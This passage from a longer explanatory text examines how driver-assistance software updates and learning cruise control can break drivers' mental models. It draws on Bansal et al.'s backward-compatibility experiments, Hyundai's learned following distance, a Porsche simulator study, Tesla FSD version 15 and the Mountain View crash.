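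In a shorter account of the work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues distinguish compatibility with one person's mental model from compatibility with the old version as a whole. An update is compatible with a particular user if it still works in every situation where the old version worked and the user trusted it. A new error in a situation where the user never trusted the system doesn't make the update incompatible by this standard. A manufacturer that sends the same software to many cars cannot know what each driver trusts, so it would have to preserve everything the old version did correctly.

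The lowest possible value of *C* also depends on the accuracy of both versions. If an old version handles 900 of 1,000 situations and a new one handles 940, the new one fails in 60. At worst, the old version handled all 60 of those, and *C* is 840/900, or about 0.93. When both versions are accurate, *C* can therefore be high even if the update introduces many new failures.

### A game with an assistant that changes

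To find out whether new errors hurt, Bansal and colleagues hired people through an online job marketplace to play a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A computer assistant called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and at first 80 per cent of its answers were right. Players could accept Marvin's answer or choose a "compute" option that always gave the correct one.

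Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer from Marvin, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing. Someone who always accepted would break even on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong. Its mistakes depended on the objects' visible features (it might be wrong about blue squares, for instance), and players saw the result after every round.

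After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For others, Marvin now made errors in a narrower set of cases, such as only small blue squares, so they could still rely on it wherever they had learned to trust it. For a third group, the update introduced errors in new kinds of cases.

Players did better after a compatible update, but after the incompatible one they did worse than if Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn the new pattern. Their performance eventually settled again.

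The payoffs help to explain the result. With the extra accuracy, a player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would gain at most 4 cents in each of five more rounds out of every hundred. That comes to at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, so accepting a single new error wiped out the gain. Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate decisions in which mistakes are serious, as they surely are in driving. The experiment shows that a more accurate assistant can leave people worse off, but experiments with other payoffs would be needed to show how often this happens.

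### Penalising new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the old version. It adjusts the new one to reduce a number called the loss, which is large when the program gives the correct answer a low probability. If the program assigns the correct answer a probability *p*, a standard loss for that case is

*L* = −ln *p*

Bansal and colleagues added a penalty, which they call dissonance and which applies only to cases the old version got right:

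*L*<sub>*c*</sub> = *L* + *λ* · *D*

Here *D* equals *L* if the old version was right about the case, and zero if it was wrong. The developer chooses *λ*. When *λ* is 0, training is ordinary, and when it is 1, mistakes count double on cases the old version got right. A program that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 then has a loss of 0.69 on a case the old version got wrong, and 1.39 on a case the old version got right.

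The researchers tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, without the penalty. They did this for three predictions: whether a convict would commit another crime, a borrower would fail to repay, or a patient would die in hospital. They used logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network). The performance score in the table is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases.

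| Prediction | Method | Old version | New version | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

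Every new version performed better than its predecessor but failed on a good part of the cases its predecessor had got right, as many as 60 per cent of them in the worst instance. The size of the improvement does not predict how many correct answers are lost. In predicting hospital deaths, the neural network improved more than the logistic regression and also kept far more of the old version's correct answers.

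These scores are probably much lower than a real driving update would get. Few manufacturers would sell a system trained on 200 examples and then retrain it on 25 times as many. A weak old version also gets some cases right by luck, and no user could have learned to rely on those. But the losses occur because ordinary training doesn't reward a new version for keeping the old one's successes, and that should also be true of driving systems.

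The penalty let developers trade some performance for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues found that the first gains in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but further gains could reduce it considerably. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, which worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence was a poor model to copy.

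### Updates fitted to one user

The penalty weights all old successes equally, although any one user depends on only some of them. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, therefore gave extra weight to cases from each user's own history. They trained eight personalised variants for each user, picked the one that did best on part of that user's data and tested it on another part. They measured performance by the area under the curve of accuracy against compatibility, which is larger when improving one means giving up less of the other.

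On average, the personalised versions improved this trade-off by around 20 per cent, but the results varied widely. In one experiment, the program predicted whether students would answer a question correctly at the first attempt. The trade-off improved by more than 300 per cent for one of the ten students and became slightly worse for three. Students whose history was unlike everyone else's tended to gain most. The gains were smaller when the researchers fitted updates to groups instead of individuals.

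The "users" in these experiments were people in existing datasets, and none of them used the programs. Martinez and colleagues therefore measured changes in prediction errors and could not observe whether anyone's mental model stayed more accurate.

The idea is appealing for cars because a commuter's software could prioritise preserving its behaviour on the bends and junctions of the daily route, where the driver has probably stopped watching closely. But each car would then have its own version of the software, and fleet learning would have the main drawbacks of on-board learning.

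### More accurate, with more uncaught failures

The risk to driver and car together depends on what the software gets wrong and whether the driver catches it. A hypothetical example shows how an update can improve one of these and worsen the other.

The old version handles 900 of 1,000 situations, and its drivers know which 100 it fails in. The new version handles 940. It fixes 80 of the old failures but fails in 40 situations that the old version handled, so *C* is 860/900, or about 0.96. This update disrupts relatively little, since 60 failures scattered at random would include about 54 situations that the old version handled. Suppose that drivers catch 95 per cent of failures where they expect them and 30 per cent where they do not.

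- Old version: 100 expected failures × 0.05 = 5 uncaught.
- New version: 20 expected failures × 0.05 + 40 unexpected failures × 0.70 = 1 + 28 = 29 uncaught.

The software fails 40 per cent less often, but the driver misses almost six times as many failures. To keep missed failures below five at the same accuracy, no more than three of the 60 failures could be new, which means a *C* of about 0.997.

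The harm may be temporary. Once drivers have learned about the 40 new failures, only 60 × 0.05 = 3 failures per 1,000 situations go uncaught, two fewer than under the old version. Until then, the update in this example causes 24 extra uncaught failures per 1,000 situations, so it takes 12,000 situations with full knowledge to make up for 1,000 without it. If another update introduces new failures before that point, drivers may never see a net benefit.

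The comparison depends on the catch rates, and 30 per cent may be too low for a driver who is looking at the road. In the Munich simulator experiment, nearly all the drivers avoided the barrier, though they had plenty of time to react. If drivers caught 90 per cent of unexpected failures, the new version in the example would leave five uncaught, the same as the old one.

High compatibility does not guarantee fewer uncaught failures either. Suppose the update introduces no new failures and reduces the old ones from 100 to 60, so that *C* is 1. If drivers pay less attention because the system is better, and the share of expected failures they catch falls from 95 to 90 per cent, they miss six instead of five. Carsten and Martens warned of this loss of attention, and a penalty on new errors does not prevent it.

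### From separate decisions to continuous driving

Bansal and colleagues had cars in mind as well as hospitals. Their examples include a driver supervising a semi-autonomous vehicle, and they mention Tesla's over-the-air updates as a case of the same difficulty. In their simpler experiment, Marvin gave advice on one object at a time, and nothing happened until the player accepted or rejected it. A driver-assistance system, however, acts unless the driver stops it, so a driver who is looking at a phone has in effect accepted whatever the car does next.

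The players also had advantages that drivers lack. They could get the correct answer whenever they had doubts, and they learned after each round whether they had chosen well. At 80 per cent accuracy, Marvin made about 15 mistakes in the first 75 rounds, so players had many examples to learn from. A driver may not encounter a car's limits for months. Drivers who brake early never find out whether the updated system would have worked, and waiting to find out could cause a crash. Players recovered from the incompatible update within the same game, but drivers would probably take far longer.

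Other differences between the game and driving favour the driver. Players could not judge an object themselves, because the researchers had made the correct answers random, whereas a driver can see a stationary lorry and brake without knowing how the software works. Knowledge of the system matters most when the driver is looking elsewhere, or when a failure leaves too little time for an unprepared driver to react. An incompatible update should therefore harm attentive drivers less than the game suggests, but it could do lasting harm to those who have stopped paying attention on familiar roads.

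It is also unclear what to count, because a drive has no natural division into cases, whereas Marvin's objects came one by one. The software's actions also affect which situations it meets next. If the new version enters a bend more slowly, it never faces the situation that the old version faced in the middle of the bend. A manufacturer could replay recorded or simulated scenes through both versions and calculate *C* from those, but the result would depend on which scenes it chose. It would also have to weight the scenes by severity, because the plain formula counts a slight drift off centre as much as a failure to brake.

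The game gives some reason to think that improved driving software can make a person and a machine perform worse together when the software fails in new places. This is worth testing with drivers, and the size of the effect on the road is unknown.

### The cost of keeping the old version

A manufacturer could avoid incompatible updates by freezing the software. But if the new version is safer, every month of delay leaves people in cars that fail more often, and some of them will die in crashes that the update would have prevented. Those crashes are easy to overlook because nobody would blame them on an update that was never released.

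The worked example supports this reply for many drivers. It assumed that every driver knew all the old version's failures, but studies of ACC give little reason to believe that. The table below applies the same numbers to drivers who did not know them all. It also includes a hypothetical compromise that handles 930 situations and fails in 70, with only two of those failures being new.

| Uncaught failures per 1,000 situations | Old version | More accurate version | Compatible compromise |
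|---|---|---|---|
| Driver knows the old version's failures | 5 | 29 | 4.8 |
| Driver knows none of them and catches 30% everywhere | 70 | 42 | 49 |
| Driver is not watching at all | 100 | 60 | 70 |

The more accurate version is worse for the well-informed driver and better for the other two, who had no useful expectations for it to disrupt. In a fleet made up only of the first two types, it would reduce uncaught failures overall as long as fewer than about 54 per cent of drivers were well informed. The case for a quick update is therefore strongest where drivers understand their cars least. Even when total failures fall, the update shifts some of the risk onto drivers who had made the effort to learn how their cars behave.

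The compromise beats the old version in every row, so a manufacturer does not have to choose between freezing the software and releasing whichever version scores highest. But it may not be able to train such a version. Bansal and colleagues found that the early gains in compatibility sacrificed little performance, but a *C* of 0.998 lies in the range where gains sacrifice much more. They also considered retraining the user, but doubted that this is always practical, because updates may be frequent and large, and it is often impossible to summarise the changes in a way people can understand.

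The reply also depends on knowing that the new version is safer. If "safer" means fewer crashes with ordinary drivers at the wheel, the case for releasing it is very strong. But the evidence before release will often concern only the software, and better software does not settle whether ordinary drivers will crash less. Even whether people are safer with partial automation than without it is an open question, according to Reagan and colleagues. They note that the system's support should make a distracted driver safer, other things being equal, but may also lead drivers to become distracted more often.

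Freezing the software is hardest to defend when the old version has a known and serious defect, such as failing to brake for a certain kind of obstacle. Few drivers will have learned to expect the defect, and a narrow repair can leave most other behavior unchanged. Caution makes more sense for broad retraining, where a small average improvement comes with many changes that nobody has listed. In that case, a manufacturer could first release the new version to a small share of cars and compare their crashes and sudden driver interventions with those of similar cars still running the old one. It would have to follow both groups long enough to cover the periods before and after drivers adjust.

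## Cruise control that learns its driver: Hyundai, Kia and Genesis

Update compatibility compares one old software version with one new one, so it does not fit a cruise control that keeps learning from its driver. Hyundai Motor Group, the parent company of Hyundai, Kia and Genesis, sells such a system. Most of the public evidence about how it behaves and what drivers can find out about it comes from the group's owner's manuals.

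### How the system copies a driver

Lim (2019) reported the announcement on 21 October 2019 in *Hyundai Motor develops 'industry-first' machine learning based smart cruise control technology*. Smart Cruise Control is Hyundai Motor Group's name for ACC. In the ordinary version, drivers choose settings such as the following distance. The group argued that these settings were too coarse, because the same person may accelerate differently at low, medium and high speeds. It added that drivers who noticed the difference felt anxious and became reluctant to use the system.

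The learning version works in these steps:

1. The front camera, radar and other sensors record how the person drives and send the data to a central computer.
2. A machine-learning program extracts three things: the distance the driver keeps from the vehicle ahead, how quickly the driver accelerates, and how quickly the driver responds to driving conditions.
3. The program relates these to speed and conditions, since a driver may keep a short gap in slow city traffic and a longer one in the fast lane.
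4. When the driver turns on cruise control with the learned style selected, the system drives with those values.
5. The computer keeps revising the values to match the driver's latest habits.

In the notation *r* = *f*<sub>*m*</sub>(*s*, *θ*), only *θ* changes, although *θ* now holds a set of values for different speeds and conditions. The rules stay the same, so the system does not learn to recognise stationary cars or handle sharper bends.

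The group claimed that the system distinguishes more than 10,000 driving patterns, but did not explain how it counted them. Ten levels for each of the three habits, in ten combinations of speed and conditions, would give 10,000 patterns, so the number is little evidence of how well the system copies a driver. The group also claimed that the system avoids learning unsafe habits, but did not say which habits it considers unsafe, how short a following gap the system allows, how quickly new driving data replaces old data, or how it tested any of this.

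### What owners can find out from the manuals

Kia does warn that distance, acceleration and reaction speed may change if the driver's style changes. The warning appears in *Smart Cruise Control display and control*, from the manual for the 2024 EV6, an electric car. It is the last of 20 precautions, after advice about trailers and electromagnetic interference.

Kia adds that the owner must drive the car "sufficiently" before the system reflects their style, but gives no distance or number of hours. It also warns that the car may not follow the learned style in snow, rain or fog, or on steep slopes, and may not copy unsafe habits such as rapid acceleration. Kia does not explain what the car does instead.

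Hyundai's *Smart Cruise Control Settings*, for 2024 cars, and Genesis' *Smart Cruise Control settings*, for the 2025 GV70, describe the learning as continuous. In *Based on driving style*, for a 2027 model, Kia states that the system learns only when "you drive the vehicle". This probably excludes periods when cruise control is driving, since the system would otherwise learn from its own driving.

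All three companies tell owners that the values for distance, acceleration and reaction speed stay the same after they turn the function off. This most likely means that the car keeps the learned gap until somebody changes it, but it could also mean that the car only stores the learned values for the next time the function is on. An owner who turns the function off would get the factory settings back only under the second reading.

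It is also unclear whether turning the function off stops the learning. According to Kia's 2027 manual, the displayed style may vary whether the function is on or off. That sentence is hard to interpret, but it suggests that learning continues in the background. If so, a driver who first tries the function after a year of ownership could get the effects of a year's learning all at once.

Drivers can select the learned style in a menu, and many of these cars also let them switch with the button that sets the following distance. Kia's *Based on Driving Style*, from the 2023 EV6 manual, contradicts itself about this on a single page.

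| Manual | To leave the learned style | To return to it |
|---|---|---|
| Kia EV6 2023, main text | Press the button | Press and hold |
| Kia EV6 2023, note below it | Press and hold | Press and hold |
| Genesis GV70 2025 | Press and hold | Press and hold again |
| Kia 2027 | Unclear | Press and hold |
| Hyundai 2024 | Use the menu | Use the menu |

The 2027 instruction is unclear because Kia writes that holding the button in the learned style disables "Based on driving mode", which is the alternative to the learned style. This is probably a mistake, but a driver who takes it literally cannot tell what the button will do.

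The sign that the learned style is active can be easy to miss. According to Kia's online manual for the 2024 EV6, a message appears on the instrument cluster for two seconds. *Based on Driving Style operating*, a page for another model, gives the same time. A driver watching traffic may not look down while the message is showing. The distance level and target distance stay on the display and follow the learned style, but Kia describes no other label in either manual.

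The page of the same title for a 2027 model describes a display that shows the distance level and target distance in white when the learned style is on. It mentions no timed message. Kia's manual for the 2026 Tasman pickup shows a white dashed box around the distance symbol and white dashed brackets around the vehicle ahead. These white indicators should help a driver who knows what they mean, because they do not vanish after two seconds.

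White markings show the active mode, *m*, but not that the learned values, *θ*, have changed since last month. For that, the driver can open a menu and select "View driving style analysis". According to Genesis' *Driver assistance*, a manual for the car's central screen, this option shows what the system has learned about the driver and lets the driver change the values by hand. It is useful, but a driver who hasn't noticed a change has little reason to open it.

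### From 61 metres to 43

Take a learned gap that shrinks from 2.0 to 1.4 seconds. These numbers are illustrative, since the group has not published the range its system uses. The distance *d* to the vehicle ahead is speed *v* multiplied by the time gap *T*:

*d* = *v* · *T*

At 110 km/h, or about 30.6 metres per second, the distance falls from 61 metres to 43.

Suppose that the vehicle ahead brakes hard, cruise control fails to respond, and the driver brakes equally hard after a reaction time *t*. Both vehicles then need the same distance to stop once they start braking. The driver avoids a collision if the distance covered while reacting is shorter than the gap:

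*v* · *t* < *v* · *T*, so *t* < *T*

The driver therefore has 1.4 seconds to react instead of 2.0. If both vehicles brake at 7 metres per second squared and the driver reacts after 1.8 seconds, the car would stop about six metres behind the vehicle ahead with the old gap. With the new gap, it would hit that vehicle at about 47 km/h, when the vehicle ahead had almost stopped.

If cruise control brakes as it should, the lost 0.6 seconds matters much less. A gap of 1.4 seconds is also within the range drivers can choose themselves. The 2014 Kia Cadenza had four settings, from 52.5 down to 25 metres at 90 km/h, or 2.1 down to 1.0 seconds. ManualsLib's *Driver assistance system* lists nearly the same steps for the 2024 EV6.

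A driver who presses a button for a shorter gap knows they have done so, but a learned gap can shrink without the driver noticing. If it shrinks by 0.01 seconds on each of 60 days, the car follows about 30 centimetres closer each day at 110 km/h. Few drivers would notice that, although they might notice a sudden change of the full 18 metres.

The gap a driver keeps in manual driving may also be too short for cruise control. Drivers choose that gap while controlling their own speed, with a foot near the pedals. When cruise control takes over, they may watch the road less closely and so react more slowly if they have to intervene.

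### How a driver could misjudge a learned setting

A driver who wants more distance in heavy rain might briefly press the distance button. In the 2014 Cadenza, each press moved to the next distance setting. According to the main text of the 2023 EV6 manual, the same press switches the car to another mode if the learned style is active. If the note below is correct, the car stays in the learned style after a brief press, and a driver who relied on the main text would wrongly think it had changed modes. That driver might brake too late, which would be a mode error if the delay would have been safe in the mode they thought was active.

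A driver can also know which mode is active but expect the wrong following distance. Someone who learned six months ago that the car stays well back may not realise that it has since adapted to follow more closely in dense commuter traffic.

Rain could cause a different surprise. If the car stops following the learned style when it rains, its behaviour changes without any command from the driver. Woods and Sarter included automatic changes of this kind among the conditions they associated with automation surprises. The car may well become more cautious, but the driver can't tell this from Kia's warning.

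If the learned values remain after the function is turned off, a used car could follow other vehicles as closely as its previous owner did until the buyer changes the settings.

No published controlled study appears to have examined drivers using the Hyundai system. These hazards are inferred from its design and manuals, and it is unknown how often they occur or whether any has contributed to a crash. Investigators could not tell from an ordinary crash report whether one had contributed, because they would need the learned values the car was using at the time.

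### Two drivers in one car

If two people share a car, the system may learn from both. AutoTrader.ca's *6 World and Segment Firsts in the 2021 Genesis GV80* (2020), which covers an early model with the system, describes the learning as tied to driver profiles, with a separate style for each person. That would solve most of the problem, but the manuals do not clearly confirm it.

Kia's *Personalized Profile and Vehicle Settings* lists the settings a profile stores, including seat position, radio presets and navigation voice volume, but not the cruise-control style. Kia refers owners to another manual for more information, so the omission does not prove that both drivers share one style.

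Suppose they do, and that the system simply averages the gaps it observes. One partner does 80 per cent of the driving and keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds, while the other keeps 2.2 seconds:

0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 1.4 seconds

The partner who drives less would then get a gap 0.8 seconds shorter than the one they normally keep, or about 24 metres less at 110 km/h. The more frequent driver would hardly notice the other's influence. A system that gave more weight to recent driving would shift towards the gap preferred by whoever had just used the car, so one partner's holiday trip could change the gap the other gets on their next drive.

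Separate profiles would help only if the car loads the correct one. When a driver unlocks the car with a phone linked to their profile, the car loads that profile. With an ordinary smart key, a card key or an unlinked phone, it loads the most recently active profile. Hyundai's *Personalized Profile and Vehicle Settings* gives the same rules for 2026 cars. If profiles contain the learned style, a partner who takes the smart key could drive with the other person's following distance and train the other person's profile.

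### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Drivers may find a cruise control that imitates their own style easier to predict than one with a factory setting. If the car slows for a queue when its owner would, the owner can use their own driving as a mental model and should notice when the car reacts late. Drivers would also have less reason to correct the car with the pedals. Every correction changes the state of the cruise control, as Degani's override did before his car sped up on the exit ramp, so fewer corrections would mean fewer chances for that kind of mode error.

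This argument assumes that people recognise their own driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this with 15 students in a simulator. The students first drove, then returned later as passengers in simulated autonomous cars. For each of four tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow vehicle, they experienced an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers had smoothed out quirks that might have given it away.

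Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, though the difference was significant in only two of the four tasks when analysed separately. In each task, between 80 and 93 per cent chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46 and 67 per cent had misidentified their own style.

A cruise control that accurately copies its owner's driving may therefore feel too aggressive to that owner, and may not even seem familiar. The experiment had few participants, who had only four styles to choose from and did not have to supervise the car, so it cannot show how ACC users would react. People can also get used to a style over months, which a short simulator session does not capture.

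Later work also gives mixed support to the idea of copying the driver's own style. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) describes a simulator study of how automated cars position themselves in their lane. Some participants preferred a style like their own, but most preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. Only 47 per cent clearly noticed general differences between the styles, while 50 per cent noticed them partly and 3 per cent not at all. They compared the styles within one study, so a gradual change over several months would probably be even harder to notice.

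Recent research nevertheless aims for more personalisation. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes current products as often limited to a few presets and sets the goal of a car that continuously learns its user's preferences on board. *Drive My Way* (2026) presents a neural network that drives using camera images and worded instructions, and adapts to a person's long-term preferences and short-term requests. In one of its user studies, people watched clips of the same scene driven in a conservative, neutral or aggressive style and judged whether the driving matched the instruction. The system matched the instructions better than an earlier one, but watching clips does not test whether someone can supervise the car.

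### A simulator study of a system that learns from corrections

In the closest controlled test, researchers at Porsche and three universities studied a cruise control that uses map data to adjust its speed for bends and speed limits (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*). It learned from drivers' corrections while it was operating, whereas the Hyundai system seems to learn from manual driving. Learning from corrections avoids assuming that people want the car to drive exactly as they do.

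When a driver pressed a pedal, the program moved the start of the correction up to three seconds earlier, because people react late. It then took the average of the car's speed and the corrected driver's speed at each point *d* along the road, and smoothed the result:

*v*<sub>new</sub>(*d*) = [*v*<sub>car</sub>(*d*) + *v*<sub>driver</sub>(*d*)] / 2

When a driver corrected the car's speed with a pedal, the system moved its normal speed halfway toward the driver's for the next drive. If a driver wants 90 km/h where the car does 80, and corrects it fully each time, the car moves to 85, then 87.5, then 88.75. When drivers changed the set speed instead of pressing a pedal, the system adopted the change directly.

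The 43 participants, all regular users of driver assistance, drove a winding 4.5 km rural route three times with the fixed version, then three times with the learning version. They knew that the systems adjusted to their preferences in some way, but not how the two versions differed.

| | Fixed version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
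| Share of driving time with pedal corrections | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of driving time with any correction | 54.7% | 23.0% |

Of the 43 participants, 40 rated the learned speeds higher than the fixed ones. But everyone drove the fixed version first, so practice with the route may explain some of the improvement. The fall in corrections is also partly a result of how the researchers counted them. The learning version remembered earlier changes to the set speed, so only new ones were counted, while drivers of the fixed version had to repeat their changes on every drive.

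Drivers complained most often that the system gave them too little information. The display could show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of earlier corrections. Participants wanted an icon or short text explaining this. Six people rated the learning version worse overall. Several drivers said they preferred the fixed version mainly because the learning version's behavior was poorly communicated, even though they liked the learned speeds better.

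The system also learned from accidental corrections, and the affected drivers found them difficult and irritating to undo. This is partly because the averaging that keeps the car from overreacting to one mistake also makes the mistake slower to remove. An accidental slowdown of 10 km/h makes the car 5 km/h slower on the next drive. If the driver corrects it fully each time, the error falls to 2.5 km/h on the drive after that, then 1.25 km/h. Schwager and colleagues suggest learning only from corrections that a driver makes consistently over several drives.

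The experiment measured satisfaction and corrections, so it does not show whether drivers could predict the car better or would have caught a failure sooner. Fewer corrections could mean that drivers agreed with the car, or that they had become less involved in controlling it. The session lasted an hour and participants drove the same road again within minutes, whereas an owner of a learning car has months to forget how it used to behave.

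### When the learned style is out of date

Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that drivers' habits change, stored preferences become outdated, and software updates can alter what a vehicle can do. A profile that worked on familiar trips may then mislead the driver and misdirect the car. Feng's paper is an analysis, not an experiment, and mainly covers Level 3 systems, but the concern applies just as well to cruise control.

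Frequent use of the Hyundai system could make this worse. If it learns only from manual driving, someone who uses cruise control for nearly every motorway trip gives it little new information about how they drive at high speed. The little it does get may come from unusual trips, such as those made in bad weather or in a hurry.

Feng also separates a driver's preferences from their readiness to act. A record that someone likes assertive driving is not evidence that they are attentive now. This is a reason for cruise control to have a minimum gap that does not depend on the driver's habits, and perhaps to keep a longer gap than they choose when driving by hand.

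Feng calls for long-term tests that include changes in the vehicle's abilities, corrections to remembered preferences and recovery after failures. For the Hyundai system, researchers could follow new owners for six months, with the learning turned on in only half the cars. Every few weeks, they could ask the owners how far behind other vehicles their car follows, then compare the answers with the recorded gap. At the end, they could simulate a failure to see whether owners who had missed a change in the gap also braked too late.

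## Software trained on fleet data: Tesla and the Mountain View crash

Hyundai's cruise control learns from whoever drives the car, while Tesla relies mainly on fleet learning. Tesla's partial automation systems include Autopilot, which combines ACC with lane keeping and is meant mainly for motorways, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system that needs constant supervision.

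Chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, according to *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), an article from Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla. By then, at least twelve EU countries allowed the system. Some customers' cars have an older computer, Hardware 3, which Musk said has about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor. He had already admitted that Hardware 3 would never run FSD without supervision. Two owners of the same model may therefore have cars that drive differently.

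### From the fleet to the driver

A new version reaches the driver in roughly these steps:

1. Cars store data about what the system and the driver do, and can send it to Tesla by radio link.
2. Tesla selects useful examples, such as drives through fog, and labels them.
3. Engineers train neural networks on the examples and compare the result with earlier versions.
4. Tesla releases the new version to a small group of owners, then to everyone with suitable equipment.
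5. The car downloads and installs it, and the owner can read the release notes.

In addition to fleet data, Tesla used millions of internet videos to train part of FSD version 15, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Early-access owners began to receive this version on 21 November 2026, and Musk promised a wide release in December.

Drivers can also miss software versions when they let a subscription lapse. FSD costs $99 a month in the United States, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and customers can cancel at any time. Someone who subscribes for a summer holiday and again the next spring may return to a system that Tesla has retrained several times, but still expect it to behave like the old one.

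### Why a retrained network is hard to describe

In an older design, one part of the software finds the lane lines and vehicles, and another applies rules that programmers wrote, so a change to a rule is easy to describe. An end-to-end network is a single trained program that turns camera images into driving actions. Tesla moved FSD's city driving to such a network with version 12, in 2024.

Let *x* be the camera images and *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The car's response is then

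*r* = *g*(*x*, *w*)

A simple way to train the network is to show it *N* recorded scenes and adjust the weights until its response to each scene *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is close to *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, what a good driver did there. Training then makes this average error as small as possible:

*E* = (1/*N*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [*g*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *w*) − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>]²

Tesla's own method is surely more elaborate, but the difficulty is the same. Suppose engineers add thousands of scenes in which drivers slow down for standing water. Training changes each weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub> by some small amount Δ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>, and the response to any scene *x* shifts by about

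Δ*r*(*x*) ≈ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (∂*g*/∂*w*<sub>*j*</sub>) · Δ*w*<sub>*j*</sub>

The weights change by the same amounts for every scene, but the sensitivity of the response to each weight, ∂*g*/∂*w*<sub>*j*</sub>, differs from scene to scene. The car may now also slow down on dry, shiny tarmac because it looks a little like water. No line of the program contains this change, so engineers find it only if they test the new version on such a road.

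Testing gives developers a list of scenes, which they still have to turn into advice for drivers. If the new version brakes later in 40 of 10,000 test scenes, they may watch all 40 and find nothing in common, or only something a driver would never notice, such as the angle of a shadow. An honest description of the change could then be too vague to use or too long to read.

Manufacturers should still disclose something. They could group their test results by situations that drivers recognise, such as stationary vehicles in rain, and report which groups got worse. Tesla may already have much of what it would need to do this. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) notes that the company's internal documents often use "regressions" to measure performance. In ordinary software development, a regression is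 something that used to work and no longer does, so counting regressions is close to measuring update compatibility. However, NHTSA asked Tesla to define the term, so Tesla may use it differently.

### What version 15's release notes leave out

Tesla's notes for version 15 list better detection of road signs, small animals and debris, better avoidance of deep standing water, and several new functions. They don't mention any driving situation that the new version handles worse than the old one. The main claim is that the "critical intervention rate" improved 25-fold. Tesla doesn't give the starting rate, define a critical intervention, or identify the situations in which drivers still need to intervene.

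Suppose the old version needed a critical intervention every 1,000 miles (an invented rate) and the new one needs one every 25,000. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would go from 12 interventions a year to an average of 0.48. If they occur at random, the chance of a year without one is e<sup>−0.48</sup>, or about 62 per cent, so most such drivers would get no practice at intervening that year.

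Whether lost practice outweighs the improvement depends on how reliably drivers caught failures before. If they caught 95 per cent of the 12 failures a year, they missed 0.6, which is more than the new version would produce in total, so they would be safer even if they stopped paying attention altogether. If they caught 99 per cent, they missed 0.12 a year, and they would now have to catch three-quarters of the rarer failures to do as well. The 99 per cent figure is probably more accurate for serious failures, since a missed one can easily end in a crash.

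Version 15 also includes some on-board learning. FSD can slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster driving profile. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there. This learning is easier to follow than Hyundai's learned following distance, because the change happens at a definite moment and the driver can delete saved locations from a menu. But someone else who drives the car may still expect it to slow down there.

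The system now monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster profiles, which Tesla lists as an improvement. Drivers who rely on a warning when they look away too long may therefore get it later or not at all. On 13 October 2026, before version 15 appeared, a Tesla hit a parked police car at a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends cautions that investigators had not confirmed that the system was on.

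The new version's "Reality View" might also help drivers. It generates a live picture of the car and its surroundings and shows what FSD plans to do, which helps answer one of Wiener's questions, what the automation will do next. According to Teslarati, the picture comes from the same model that steers the car. If that model misses a stationary lorry, the picture will probably leave it out too. A driver could notice the omission by comparing the screen with the road, but the screen alone would give false reassurance.

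### Six seconds in Mountain View

The best-documented case of a Tesla driver who knew about a recurring fault is older than FSD. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving his Model X to work with Autopilot on when it steered into a motorway barrier. He died in hospital that day. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

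Huang was driving south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in the second lane from the left. The lane to his left was an exit for State Route 85. Where the two lanes parted, a triangle of paved road called a gore separated them. It was 630 feet (192 metres) long and widened to about 17.5 feet (5.3 metres) at the concrete barrier at its end.

A white line ran along each side of the gore, with no stripes in between to mark it as off limits. The right-hand line, which was also the left edge of Huang's lane, had faded along the first half of the gore, and the left-hand line was easier to see. Software that looks for two lines with a lane between them could mistake such a space for a lane.

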